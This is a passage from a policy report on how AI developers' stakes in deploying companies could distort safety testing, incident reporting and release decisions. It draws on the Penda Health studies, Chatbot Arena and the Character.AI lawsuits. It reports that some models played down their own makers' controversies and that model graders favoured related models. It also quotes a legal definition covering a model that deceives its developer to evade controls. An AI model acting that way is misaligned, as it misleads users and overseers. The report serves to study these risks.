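*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that physicians found actively harmful recommendations from AI Consult in 7.8% of 1,469 records. The records date from July to September 2024, before Penda introduced the second version of the tool. Penda's audit found no such recommendations in 99 cases. At a rate of 7.8%, the probability of that result would be about 1 in 3,000, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. The physicians may have been stricter, or the tool may have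 changed between the two reviews. Penda employees also co-wrote the larger review, so greater independence isn't a clear explanation either. Harmful advice doesn't always harm a patient, and clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the cases.

The testers' backgrounds matter as well as the number of tests. Williams and Scurrell point out that developers' internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who look for failures they can imagine. A security researcher may recognise manipulation in a message that a child would take for ordinary conversation. A developer could therefore run thousands of tests on a portfolio company's homework helper and still miss the most important ones. An outsider who saw only the number of tests would probably think the testing was thorough.

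### Models as graders

Developers often use a language model to grade answers, because people are slow and expensive. If the grader favours its maker, it could also favour products in which its maker has a stake. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories to test whether models favour their makers. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own makers' controversies more than other companies'. On a scale where 0 is no favouritism and 1 is the maximum possible, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The newest model from each of these four companies showed the least favouritism of that company's models. The study found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

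This is limited evidence about grading. Models also graded the answers in this experiment, and Finke and Casper found no sign that graders were biased when a story concerned their own maker. But the graders didn't know which model had written each answer, while a grader in a real evaluation might be told or might recognise the style. The experiment also covered only the makers themselves, not companies in which they hold shares. A model can deliberately favour a portfolio company only if it knows about the investment.

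A grader can also be biased without favoring a particular company. In Bansal and Maini's simulation, Claude preferred the model trained on Claude's answers. That model's rating was 44 points higher with Claude as the judge than with GPT-4o, a difference large enough to promote on a public leaderboard. Using graders from several developers would reduce this problem, as would hiding the product's name and the model behind it.

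### Publishing the best score

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this in the paper.

A developer that enters several versions of a model and publishes only the best score can gain even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. With that much noise, the best score from 27 identical copies would be, on average, about two standard deviations too high,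 a gain of about 22 points from luck alone. Meta's versions presumably weren't identical, so some of its gain from choosing the best would have been real improvement.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not which are safe, but publishing only the best of several attempts inflates safety scores in the same way. Unpublished attempts on the Arena left traces, whereas a developer's private tests of a portfolio company's product would not.

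### OpenAI's study with Penda Health

The 2025 study of AI Consult is an example of a developer helping to evaluate a customer's product, though OpenAI has no documented stake in the customer, Penda. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the results, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda.

Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians rated the written records of 5,666 of them. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. In the main study period, treatment errors were 12.7% less common among clinicians with the tool (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%), and diagnostic errors were 16.0% less common (6.9% to 24.2%). The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in roughly 57% of visits without the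 tool and 49% with it, and diagnostic errors in 35% without it and 29% with it.

The study had good safeguards against crude bias. The physicians who graded the patient records didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult, or even that the study was about it. A Kenyan ethics committee approved the research. OpenAI published the analysis code, but the patient records are private, so outsiders can't regrade them.

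A bigger problem is that the physicians judged the records rather than the visits. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long for clinicians with the tool and 490 for the others, so some of the apparent improvement in care could be an improvement in note-taking. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than four in ten patients responded.

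The choice of grader also made a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the records too, and found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, about 70% larger than the physicians' figure. Korom and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 may have rated the notes more favourably because another language model had already checked them during the visit. But GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other, so it wasn't obviously a worse grader. The study used the physicians' lower figure as its main result, which counts in OpenAI's favour, but a developer that could afford only AI graders would have had only the higher figure.

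A later trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, offers a partial check on these results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports on the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. Korom and Kiptinness, who also worked on the trial, declared stock options in Penda. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the outcomes.

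Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and death. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it (0.55 to 1.08). Either difference could easily be due to chance. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in failures and explained that it wasn't significant, but didn't mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The choice of figure can change a reader's impression even when no developer is involved in the analysis.

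The trial confirmed that the tool improved the records. The odds that the physicians judged a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool (1.25 to 2.34). OpenAI's involvement therefore probably didn't produce the earlier study's main finding. It is still unclear whether patients benefit. A co-author told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

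The 2025 study found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but it relied on 12 reports from Penda's own safety system. In the trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Both findings can be true, because clinicians can ignore bad advice, but causing no reported harm is a much easier standard to meet than giving no bad advice.

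### When developers own the testers

A developer can also invest in the company that does the testing. In 2025, Anthropic joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire led by Menlo Ventures, its partner in the Anthology Fund. Goodfire studies how models work internally, which could help reveal why a model behaves unsafely. The investment would matter most if Goodfire vouched for the safety of Anthropic's models or of products built on them.

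In November 2025, OpenAI led a $15 million funding round for Red Queen Bio, which works on defences against biological threats. A month later, OpenAI published the results of laboratory tests of GPT-5 that it had run with the company. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software helps companies look for security flaws in their AI products. After the purchase, a deployer that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's models and a competitor's would be relying on a tool that OpenAI owns.

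Developers' investments in safety testers could improve safety by paying for specialised work that few customers would fund. But if OpenAI owns part of a tester, the tester's managers have a reason to avoid harsh reports on OpenAI's models, because they would lose the goodwill of a shareholder and perhaps a customer. OpenAI's own gain from the tester's profits is probably trivial. The conflict of interest is therefore mainly the tester's, whereas in the Harvey example the developer would be protecting the value of its shares. Owning a tool like Promptfoo is less worrying if its code is open, because outsiders can inspect the tests and run them on other models.

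### A retest that could detect distortion

Researchers could check whether stakes distort safety evaluations by retesting matched pairs of products. Each pair would contain one product whose maker is part-owned by the model's developer and one whose maker is not. Both would do the same job, use the same model and have a similar number of customers. An independent tester would run the same unpublished questions on both, and the graders wouldn't know which product was which.

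Comparing the two products' failure rates directly would mostly show which product was better. The useful figure is the gap between each product's published failure rate and its rate in the retest:

Estimated distortion = (retest rate − published rate, with a stake) − (retest rate − published rate, without a stake)

Suppose the product in which the developer has a stake has a published failure rate of 2% and fails 5% of the retest, while the other has a published rate of 3% and fails 4%. The gaps are 3 points and 1 point, so the estimated distortion is 2 points. Subtracting the second gap removes any leniency the developer shows to all its customers, such as leniency due to fees.

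The tester could also regrade the answers to the original questions to find where the distortion arose. Suppose the first product's reported failure rate was 2%, and the tester finds a rate of 3% after regrading and 5% on new questions. About 1 point of the gap then comes from grading or selective reporting, and 2 points come from easier original questions or preparation for them. Comparing this breakdown with the other product's would show which part is linked to the stake.

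One pair would not be enough. With 1,000 questions in each test, chance alone gives the 2-point estimate a standard error of about 1.2 points. Real pairs would also differ in ways unrelated to ownership. If those differences had a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers would need about 20 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point distortion. Testing some products twice under different names, as Singh and colleagues did, would show how much the retest's own results vary.

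One weakness of this design is that a developer may write different tests for a portfolio company's product simply because it knows that product better than others, without wanting to flatter it. It would help to follow the same products before and after an investment and to check whether larger stakes go with larger gaps, a pattern the Moody's studies found. A developer may also publish evaluations only of its models and leave product tests to the deployers. Researchers could then ask the developer's staff to grade a sample of answers from both products and compare their grades with those of independent graders, but staff who know about the experiment may grade more fairly than they usually would.

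Finding suitable products to study may be the hardest part. OpenAI's offer to the Y Combinator class could provide dozens of part-owned start-ups, with earlier classes for comparison, but each stake is probably too small to matter much to OpenAI. Distortion would be most likely at the OpenAI Deployment Company, but that is a single case.

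## Whether incidents get reported

Some faults appear only after a product is in use, however well the companies tested it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends systems for reporting the harm that AI causes, because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent all of it. Such systems depend on companies reporting problems with their own products.

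### From the complaint to the public

Suppose a start-up makes note-taking software that runs on an AI model, and the model's developer owns part of the start-up. A doctor dictates a dose of 5 mg, but the software writes 50 mg. The doctor signs the note without noticing, and the patient becomes ill. News of the failure would normally have to pass from the clinic to the start-up, then to the developer, an authority and the public.

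The clinic may never connect the illness with the software, because the error in the signed note looks like the doctor's own. If a nurse spots the wrong dose in time, the clinic may correct the note and tell nobody.

If the clinic does complain, the deployer's support staff have to decide how to classify the problem. If they record it as a transcription error or as the doctor's failure to check the note, rather than as a safety incident, it may never reach anyone responsible for safety. They might also change the model's instructions for that clinic only, leaving other clinics with the same fault.

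The deployer will probably tell the developer only if it suspects the model. By then it may have deleted the recording or moved to a newer version of the model, so the developer can't reproduce the error. Some business contracts forbid the developer from keeping customers' text, so its own monitoring may have no record of the error. The developer's lawyers then have to decide whether the event meets a legal definition, which takes longer if the two companies disagree about the cause. Even if an authority receives a report, it may have to keep the contents private.

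Losses at each step multiply. Suppose clinics complain about half of the failures, the deployer records half of those complaints as safety incidents, the deployer tells the developer about half of those incidents, and the developer reports half of what it hears. The authority would learn of 1 failure in 16. If a stake in the deployer led the developer to report only a quarter of what it heard, the authority would learn of 1 in 32. An outsider would see half as many reports and could easily conclude that the product had become safer.

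### How a stake could help or hurt

A developer that owns part of a deployer may be able to see complaints that an ordinary supplier would not. It can ask for them as an investor or through a board seat, and at Ode, Anthropic engineers work inside the team. A developer that sees complaints from several companies can also recognise a fault in its model that each company took for an isolated mistake.

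Ownership can remove a reason for the developer and the deployer to expose each other's faults. When the companies are independent and a customer complains, the deployer has reason to blame the model, and the developer has reason to blame the deployer's software. Each keeps records that could embarrass the other. If the developer owns much of the deployer, both may do best when the records show that the user was at fault, for example that a doctor should have checked a note the model wrote. This adds to the developer's incentive to hide a fault when exposure is unlikely.

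Reading a portfolio company's complaints may also give a developer more to report, because most reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer not to read them. The developer would then not be hiding anything it knew, but it would lose the main safety advantage of its stake.

### Who must report, and by when

The main AI laws on incidents put duties on different companies. The EU AI Act also uses "deployer" differently from this report. It calls the company that sells an AI product under its own name the "provider" and the organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital, the "deployer". The table therefore describes each company by what it does.

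| Rule | Who must report | What | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining, or having grounds for a reasonable belief, that one has occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |
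| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Company selling a high-risk AI product | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | In practice, probably December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisation using a high-risk AI product | Serious incidents | Immediately, to the seller first and then to the authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |

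**California and New York**

Both state laws cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a critical safety incident is one of four events:

- someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
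- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escapes control.

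New York uses the same definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days from discovering it. The 72 hours can also start before discovery, when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). This makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by saying that it is still investigating. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the stricter deadline as a reversal that legislators won from the governor, who had proposed California's version.

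New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Either fine is far smaller than the $840 million OpenAI would lose if the OpenAI Deployment Company's value fell by 10%, as in the earlier example. The law does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage, so a collapse in a portfolio company's value could not by itself take an incident past the $1 billion threshold. The state seems to be preparing to enforce the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated unit on 17 November.

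The public will learn little from either state's reports. According to CalMatters (2025), Californians can't obtain their state's reports through records requests, and the Legislature and governor may receive redacted copies. California's emergency services office must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, and New York's new AI office must do the same from 2028. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the agencies have to review only the developers' reports. SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers, but according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it doesn't protect outside testers.

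**The EU**

The EU definition of a serious incident is much broader. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* summarises it as a malfunction that directly or indirectly causes even one death, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The duties in Articles 26 and 73 apply only to high-risk AI products, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement, or as safety components of regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital using such a product to report an incident to the seller first and then to the authorities. The seller hears shortly before regulators do, but it can keep the incident from them only if the hospital also stays silent. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the seller to file its own report and gives the authority seven days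 to act on it.

These rules have little effect yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that a law published in July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. Article 26 is among the postponed rules. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it may formally have applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those are not yet in force.

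Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Enforcement began a year later, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For now, a European hospital may have no duty under the Act to report a death linked to an AI product, even though the developer of the underlying model may have to report the death if it finds out.

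Under the 2026 changes, the AI Office has sole responsibility for supervising an AI system if the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Office would therefore probably supervise a product from the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls, and could compare reports about the product with reports about the model. National authorities would still supervise a product from a company in which OpenAI holds only a few per cent.

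### Failures that the laws miss

Many ordinary product failures fall outside all of these rules. If a nurse catches the 50 mg dose before anyone takes it, nobody has to report it, because the laws require actual harm in nearly every category. If an AI legal assistant invents a court case and causes a client to lose a small claim, the loss is far too small to require a report under the American laws. The EU's high-risk list covers some AI used in the administration of justice, but probably not a law firm's research tool.

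Neither state law would require a report if the wrong dose killed a patient in Ohio, because it would be a single death with no weapon, cyberattack or loss of control involved. They probably would not require reports of the deaths of young users that led to lawsuits against Character.AI either. Rules on medical devices or data breaches may cover some failures like these, but many note-taking products are not regulated as medical devices.

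Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that frontier AI laws focus on the wrong source of failure. Safety depends on the whole system, including the people who set up and use the product, but California's definition of an incident concentrates on what the model does. Its clause on deception mentions human involvement only to exclude tests designed to provoke deception. Singhal accepts that the EU's high-risk rules do better, because they give duties to each company in the supply chain.

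This gap matters especially for portfolio companies because their failures usually occur in a product that combines the model with other software. In the note-taking example, the model might have misheard the dose, or the deployer's software might have joined two sentences wrongly, and only someone with both companies' records could tell which happened. SB 53 also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so a developer that owns part of the deployer could avoid a reporting duty by blaming the deployer's software.

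There is a reasonable case for narrow rules, because regulators who received a report of every wrong answer would have far too many to read and could easily miss the few serious ones. But a law can require companies to report single deaths and dangerous near misses without requiring them to report every mistake.

### Jesse Gelsinger and gene therapy

The best-known medical case that combines share ownership with poor incident reporting is the death of Jesse Gelsinger in 1999. He was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited disease that stops the liver from removing ammonia from the blood, which diet and drugs kept under control. He volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania trial of a treatment's safety and did not expect it to cure him. On 13 September, doctors injected him with a weakened cold virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. He had a severe immune reaction and died four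 days later.

James Wilson directed the university institute behind the trial and had founded a company, Genovo, which paid for part of the institute's work in return for commercial rights to its discoveries. Wilson and the university both held shares in Genovo. When another company bought it in 2000, Wilson's shares were reportedly worth about $13.5 million and the university's about $1.4 million.

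Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the trial had continued after earlier volunteers suffered liver reactions that should have led the researchers to stop and tell the agency immediately. They also found that Gelsinger's ammonia level shortly before treatment was above the limit in the trial's plan, and that the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar treatment. In January 2000, the FDA halted the institute's gene-therapy trials.

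The US Justice Department later alleged that the researchers had made false statements about the trial to the FDA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and research ethics boards. In 2005, the University of Pennsylvania and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington each paid just over $500,000 to settle the case. Wilson and two other researchers accepted limits on their clinical work. None of them admitted wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether the statements were false. Gelsinger's family had settled its own lawsuit in 2000.

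The shareholdings and Gelsinger's death are established. The reporting failures are a regulator's findings, some of which the university disputed, and the false statements remain an allegation. Nobody has shown that the shares caused any of these failures. Researchers can also continue a risky trial because they believe in the treatment or want to be first.

Late reporting was normal in gene therapy, which makes the shares a less convincing explanation. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH asked researchers across the field about trials using the same type of virus, and learned of 691 serious adverse events. Researchers had reported only 39 of them promptly, as the rules required. Nobody seems to have checked whether researchers with shares were worse at reporting than the rest. An AI developer's failure to report an incident at a portfolio company would likewise be hard to attribute to its investment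 without knowing how often it reported incidents at other deployers.

### How companies report harm

Larger comparisons offer some evidence on how companies report harm, though they concern company funding more than shares. The Cochrane review's pooled figure on harms was too imprecise to settle much. *Adverse Effects of Inhaled Corticosteroids in Funded and Nonfunded Studies* (Nieto et al., 2007) compared studies of these asthma drugs with and without drug-company funding. Only 34.5% of the funded studies found a statistically significant increase in side effects, compared with 65.1% of the others.

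Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences in study design, such as the dose. The funded studies were then 0.94 times as likely as the others to find more side effects (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.15). The companies may have chosen tests that were less likely to reveal side effects, or they may have had good reasons to study lower doses.

Among studies that found a significant increase in side effects, those with company funding were 3.68 times as likely as the others to call the drug safe (2.14 to 6.33). An AI developer could similarly report the facts of an incident accurately but describe it as minor. Counting reports would miss this, so researchers also need to compare how companies rate the severity of similar incidents.

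Delay is easier to measure. US makers of medical devices generally have 30 days after learning of a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction to report it to the FDA. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., BMJ, 2025) examined about 4.4 million such reports from late 2019 to the end of 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% within 30 days of learning of the event, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The remaining reports had missing or unusable dates.

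About two-thirds of the late reports were nearly six months late or more. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of all late reports, so the problem may lie largely in how a few companies handled complaints. The study doesn't show whether any of them delayed reports deliberately.

A device maker reports on its own product, so this evidence is most relevant to a deployer that a developer controls. It can't show how a small stake affects reporting, because every company in the study had a full financial interest in its device. The study shows that a legal deadline doesn't guarantee that reports arrive on time, even in an industry with decades of experience. The researchers could see this only because the FDA publishes individual reports with their dates, which California and New York do not plan to do.

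### A test of delay and completeness

Researchers could test how a stake affects incident reporting by comparing deployers in which the developer has a stake with similar deployers in which it has none. Each pair should use the same model for the same kind of work, in the same country and with a similar number of users. For each incident, researchers would need the dates when the customer complained, the developer found out and the authority received a report.

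The separate dates matter because a stake could speed up one step and slow down another. Suppose an ordinary deployer takes 10 days to tell the developer about an incident, and the developer takes 5 more to report it. At a portfolio company, the developer might find out in 3 days and then wait 12. The total is 15 days in both cases, but the stake has given the developer earlier access to the information and made the developer slower to report it.

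Researchers also have to count the incidents that a company never reports. Suppose one company reports all ten of its incidents after 20 days, while another reports two of its ten after 5 days and hides the rest. If researchers count only the reported incidents, the second company seems four times as fast. A fairer measure is the share of known incidents that each company reports within a fixed period. For a 30-day period, that share would be 100% for the first company and 20% for the second.

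This requires a list of incidents that doesn't come from the companies' own reports. Researchers could build one from a survey of customers, insurance claims or an inspector's sample of complaints:

Completeness = incidents on the independent list that the company also reported ÷ all incidents on the independent list

If a customer survey finds 40 reportable incidents and the company reported 20 of them, the company's reporting is 50% complete. A study would need about 170 known incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% completeness at portfolio companies and 65% at the others. It would need more if most of the incidents came from a few companies, as most of the late device reports did.

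Several other differences between the companies could be mistaken for an effect of the stake. Developers tend to invest in fast-growing companies, whose support staff may be overwhelmed. Portfolio companies may also get new models early, before anyone has found the worst faults. A company with good monitoring will discover more of its minor incidents and may look worse than one that hardly checks. Journalists may pay more attention to companies with famous investors, which would make their incidents harder to hide. Researchers could reduce these problems by comparing incidents of similar severity and following the same companies before and after the investment.

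The EU may eventually have the best data for such a test. From December 2027, for many high-risk products, both the customer and the seller will have to report serious incidents, and the model's developer may have to report them too. Regulators could check whether the seller failed to report an incident that a hospital reported, or reported it much later. In the US, individual reports will go only to government bodies, and such high thresholds may produce very few of them. Anyone comparing the reports would also need to know which deployers each developer partly owns. New York's disclosure form must list a privately held developer's large owners, but not the developer's own stakes in other companies unless the state asks for them.

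## Decisions about release, access and enforcement

A developer that knows about a problem can decide to hold back a model, refuse to supply a particular deployer, or act against a deployer that breaks its rules. Outsiders can see more of these decisions than of private tests or unreported incidents, because they know when a model comes out and can often find out which products run on it. However, they rarely learn why the developer made a decision.

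### When to release a model

A stake in a deployer can make it more expensive for a developer to delay a model. Suppose a developer wants another month to test a new model, but a company it partly owns has already promised customers a product that needs the model. If the delay cut the deployer's value by 1%, a developer with 2% of a $100 million start-up would lose $20,000 on its shares and could ignore the loss. A developer with 60% of a $14 billion company would lose $84 million. But that developer would lose much more if the model failed badly once customers were using it, so a large owner also has a reason to finish the tests.

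Competition probably affects the timing of most releases more than a portfolio company's schedule does. Developers sell their newest models directly to the public and to thousands of businesses, and they could lose customers in both groups if they delayed a release by a month.

A stake might matter more when a developer considers a product, such as a chatbot, too risky to release under its own name. The developer can invest in a start-up that launches the chatbot instead. It then shares in the profits if the chatbot succeeds, while the start-up takes most of the blame if the chatbot harms someone. Lawsuits over Character.AI accused Google of something similar.

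### Google and Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on conversational AI at Google before they founded Character.AI. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. De Freitas led the projects that produced the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, according to the newsletter article *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

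In 2021 they reportedly asked Google to release LaMDA to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. Some Google employees had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words, as if a responsible person had written them. This account comes from the plaintiff's allegations in a lawsuit against both companies, as repeated in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). The court had to treat those allegations as true at that stage.

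The two men left in November 2021 to found Character Technologies, and launched Character.AI about a year later. People use it to chat with AI characters, many of which imitate celebrities or fictional people. The lawsuit alleged that the founders had started work on the company and first built its model while still at Google.

In May 2023, Google's cloud business began supplying Character.AI with the specialised chips it needed to run its model. In exchange, Google received a convertible note, a loan that can later turn into shares, which gave it a possible claim to part of the company. Google's role differed from that of most developers with a stake in a deployer, because Character.AI had its own model at the time and depended on Google for computing power.

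Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. Before August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to the app and that it caused his death.

On 2 August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal with Google. Google got a non-exclusive licence to the company's model, rehired both founders, hired several other important employees and gave up its convertible note. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round. The $88 price valued the company at $2.5 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025). Character.AI stayed in business and planned to use openly available models, such as Meta's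 Llama 3.1, instead of developing its own.

### The claims against Google

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, and had then returned to Google, leaving a shell of a company behind. According to Futurism, two lawsuits also allege that Google used Character.AI as an arm's-length testing ground to study how human-like chatbots affect the public, including children. Garcia (2025) testified to the US Senate that her son's death was avoidable and that the companies knew what they were doing.

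Google rejected this description of its role and told Futurism that the two businesses were "completely separate, unrelated companies". In May 2025, a Google spokesperson also told Bloomberg that "we have no ownership stake and they remain a separate company". Google had given up the convertible note by then, so the statement doesn't cover the period when Sewell was using the app. In court, Google argued that investing in Character Technologies and supplying it with services did not amount to aiding and abetting.

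That month, the court allowed two important claims against Google to proceed. One treated Google as the maker of a component. Such a company can be liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it played a substantial part in integrating the component into a product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that Character.AI could not have existed as a product without Google's chips. The court said these allegations, if true, were enough to support the claim, though it would not have been enough for Character.AI to have used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public.

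The other claim was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia would have to prove that Google gave substantial help and actually knew about the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. The court decided that Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. As for substantial help, Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. The court contrasted this with Twitter, which had won a Supreme Court case over terrorists' use of its site because it had offered them only the same service as everyone else.

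In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that evidence could have changed both conclusions. Google may have believed that either company had dealt with the concerns from 2021, and its cloud services may have been more ordinary than Garcia alleged. Goldman also warns that the component claim could make any developer liable for harm from products that others build on its model. Developers might respond by refusing to supply other companies.

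Neither claim depended on Google's convertible note. A developer with no stake could face the same claims if it supplied a product that it knew was dangerous. But a stake could make it easier to prove that the developer knew, since investors often see internal reports that ordinary suppliers don't. Like reporting deadlines, this gives a developer some reason not to investigate a portfolio company's problems too closely.

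In January 2026, before the allegations reached trial, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others, including some from Colorado, Texas and New York. The court filings contained no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Character.AI had announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

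Sisco reported in May 2025 that US Justice Department antitrust officials were also examining whether Google had structured the 2024 deal to avoid a formal merger review. The investigation was at an early stage, and officials had not accused Google of wrongdoing.

### Bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). By then Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI, as Dupré (2026) notes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company partly blamed its legal costs, but it also said in court filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without them, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

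The company announced the auction results on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney bid $20 million for certain other assets, including a licence to some of the intellectual property. Together the bids equal about 2% of the $2.5 billion valuation implied by the Google deal. The comparison is rough because the founders had left and Google already had its licence.

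The sale still needs the court's approval, and the hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Forty-two state attorneys general have tried to block it because the company's records include children's conversations. They count 2.1 million minors' accounts among more than 21 million American accounts, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Character.AI says the buyer, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, will not receive any under-18s' accounts or data.

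### Whether the stake affected Google's decisions

Character.AI's chatbot had already been public for months when Google received its convertible note, so the note could not have influenced the timing of the launch, only Google's later decisions, such as whether to keep supplying chips. There is no public evidence that anyone at Google wanted to stop supplying the company, or that the note affected the decision to continue. Google had other reasons to continue, including new business for its cloud division and perhaps a wish to stay close to two researchers whom it later rehired.

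Google also carried the app in its Play Store, but Apple carried it in its App Store too and had no reported stake in the company. The app's presence in Google's store is therefore weak evidence of special treatment.

If the account of LaMDA is accurate, the case shows that a company can refuse to release a chatbot on safety grounds and later take a financial interest in a start-up that has released a similar one. It doesn't prove that Google changed its mind about the risks or used the start-up to avoid its own rules. Shazeer and De Freitas had their own reasons to leave and launch a product, and other investors were willing to fund it.

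The case also shows that an investor can exit before a company's worst setbacks. Google gave up its note about two months before Garcia sued and two years before the bankruptcy. Nothing suggests that it did so because it expected either. But when the company collapsed, Google had no known stake left to lose, and its remaining risks were mostly legal costs and damage to its reputation.

### Who gets access to a model

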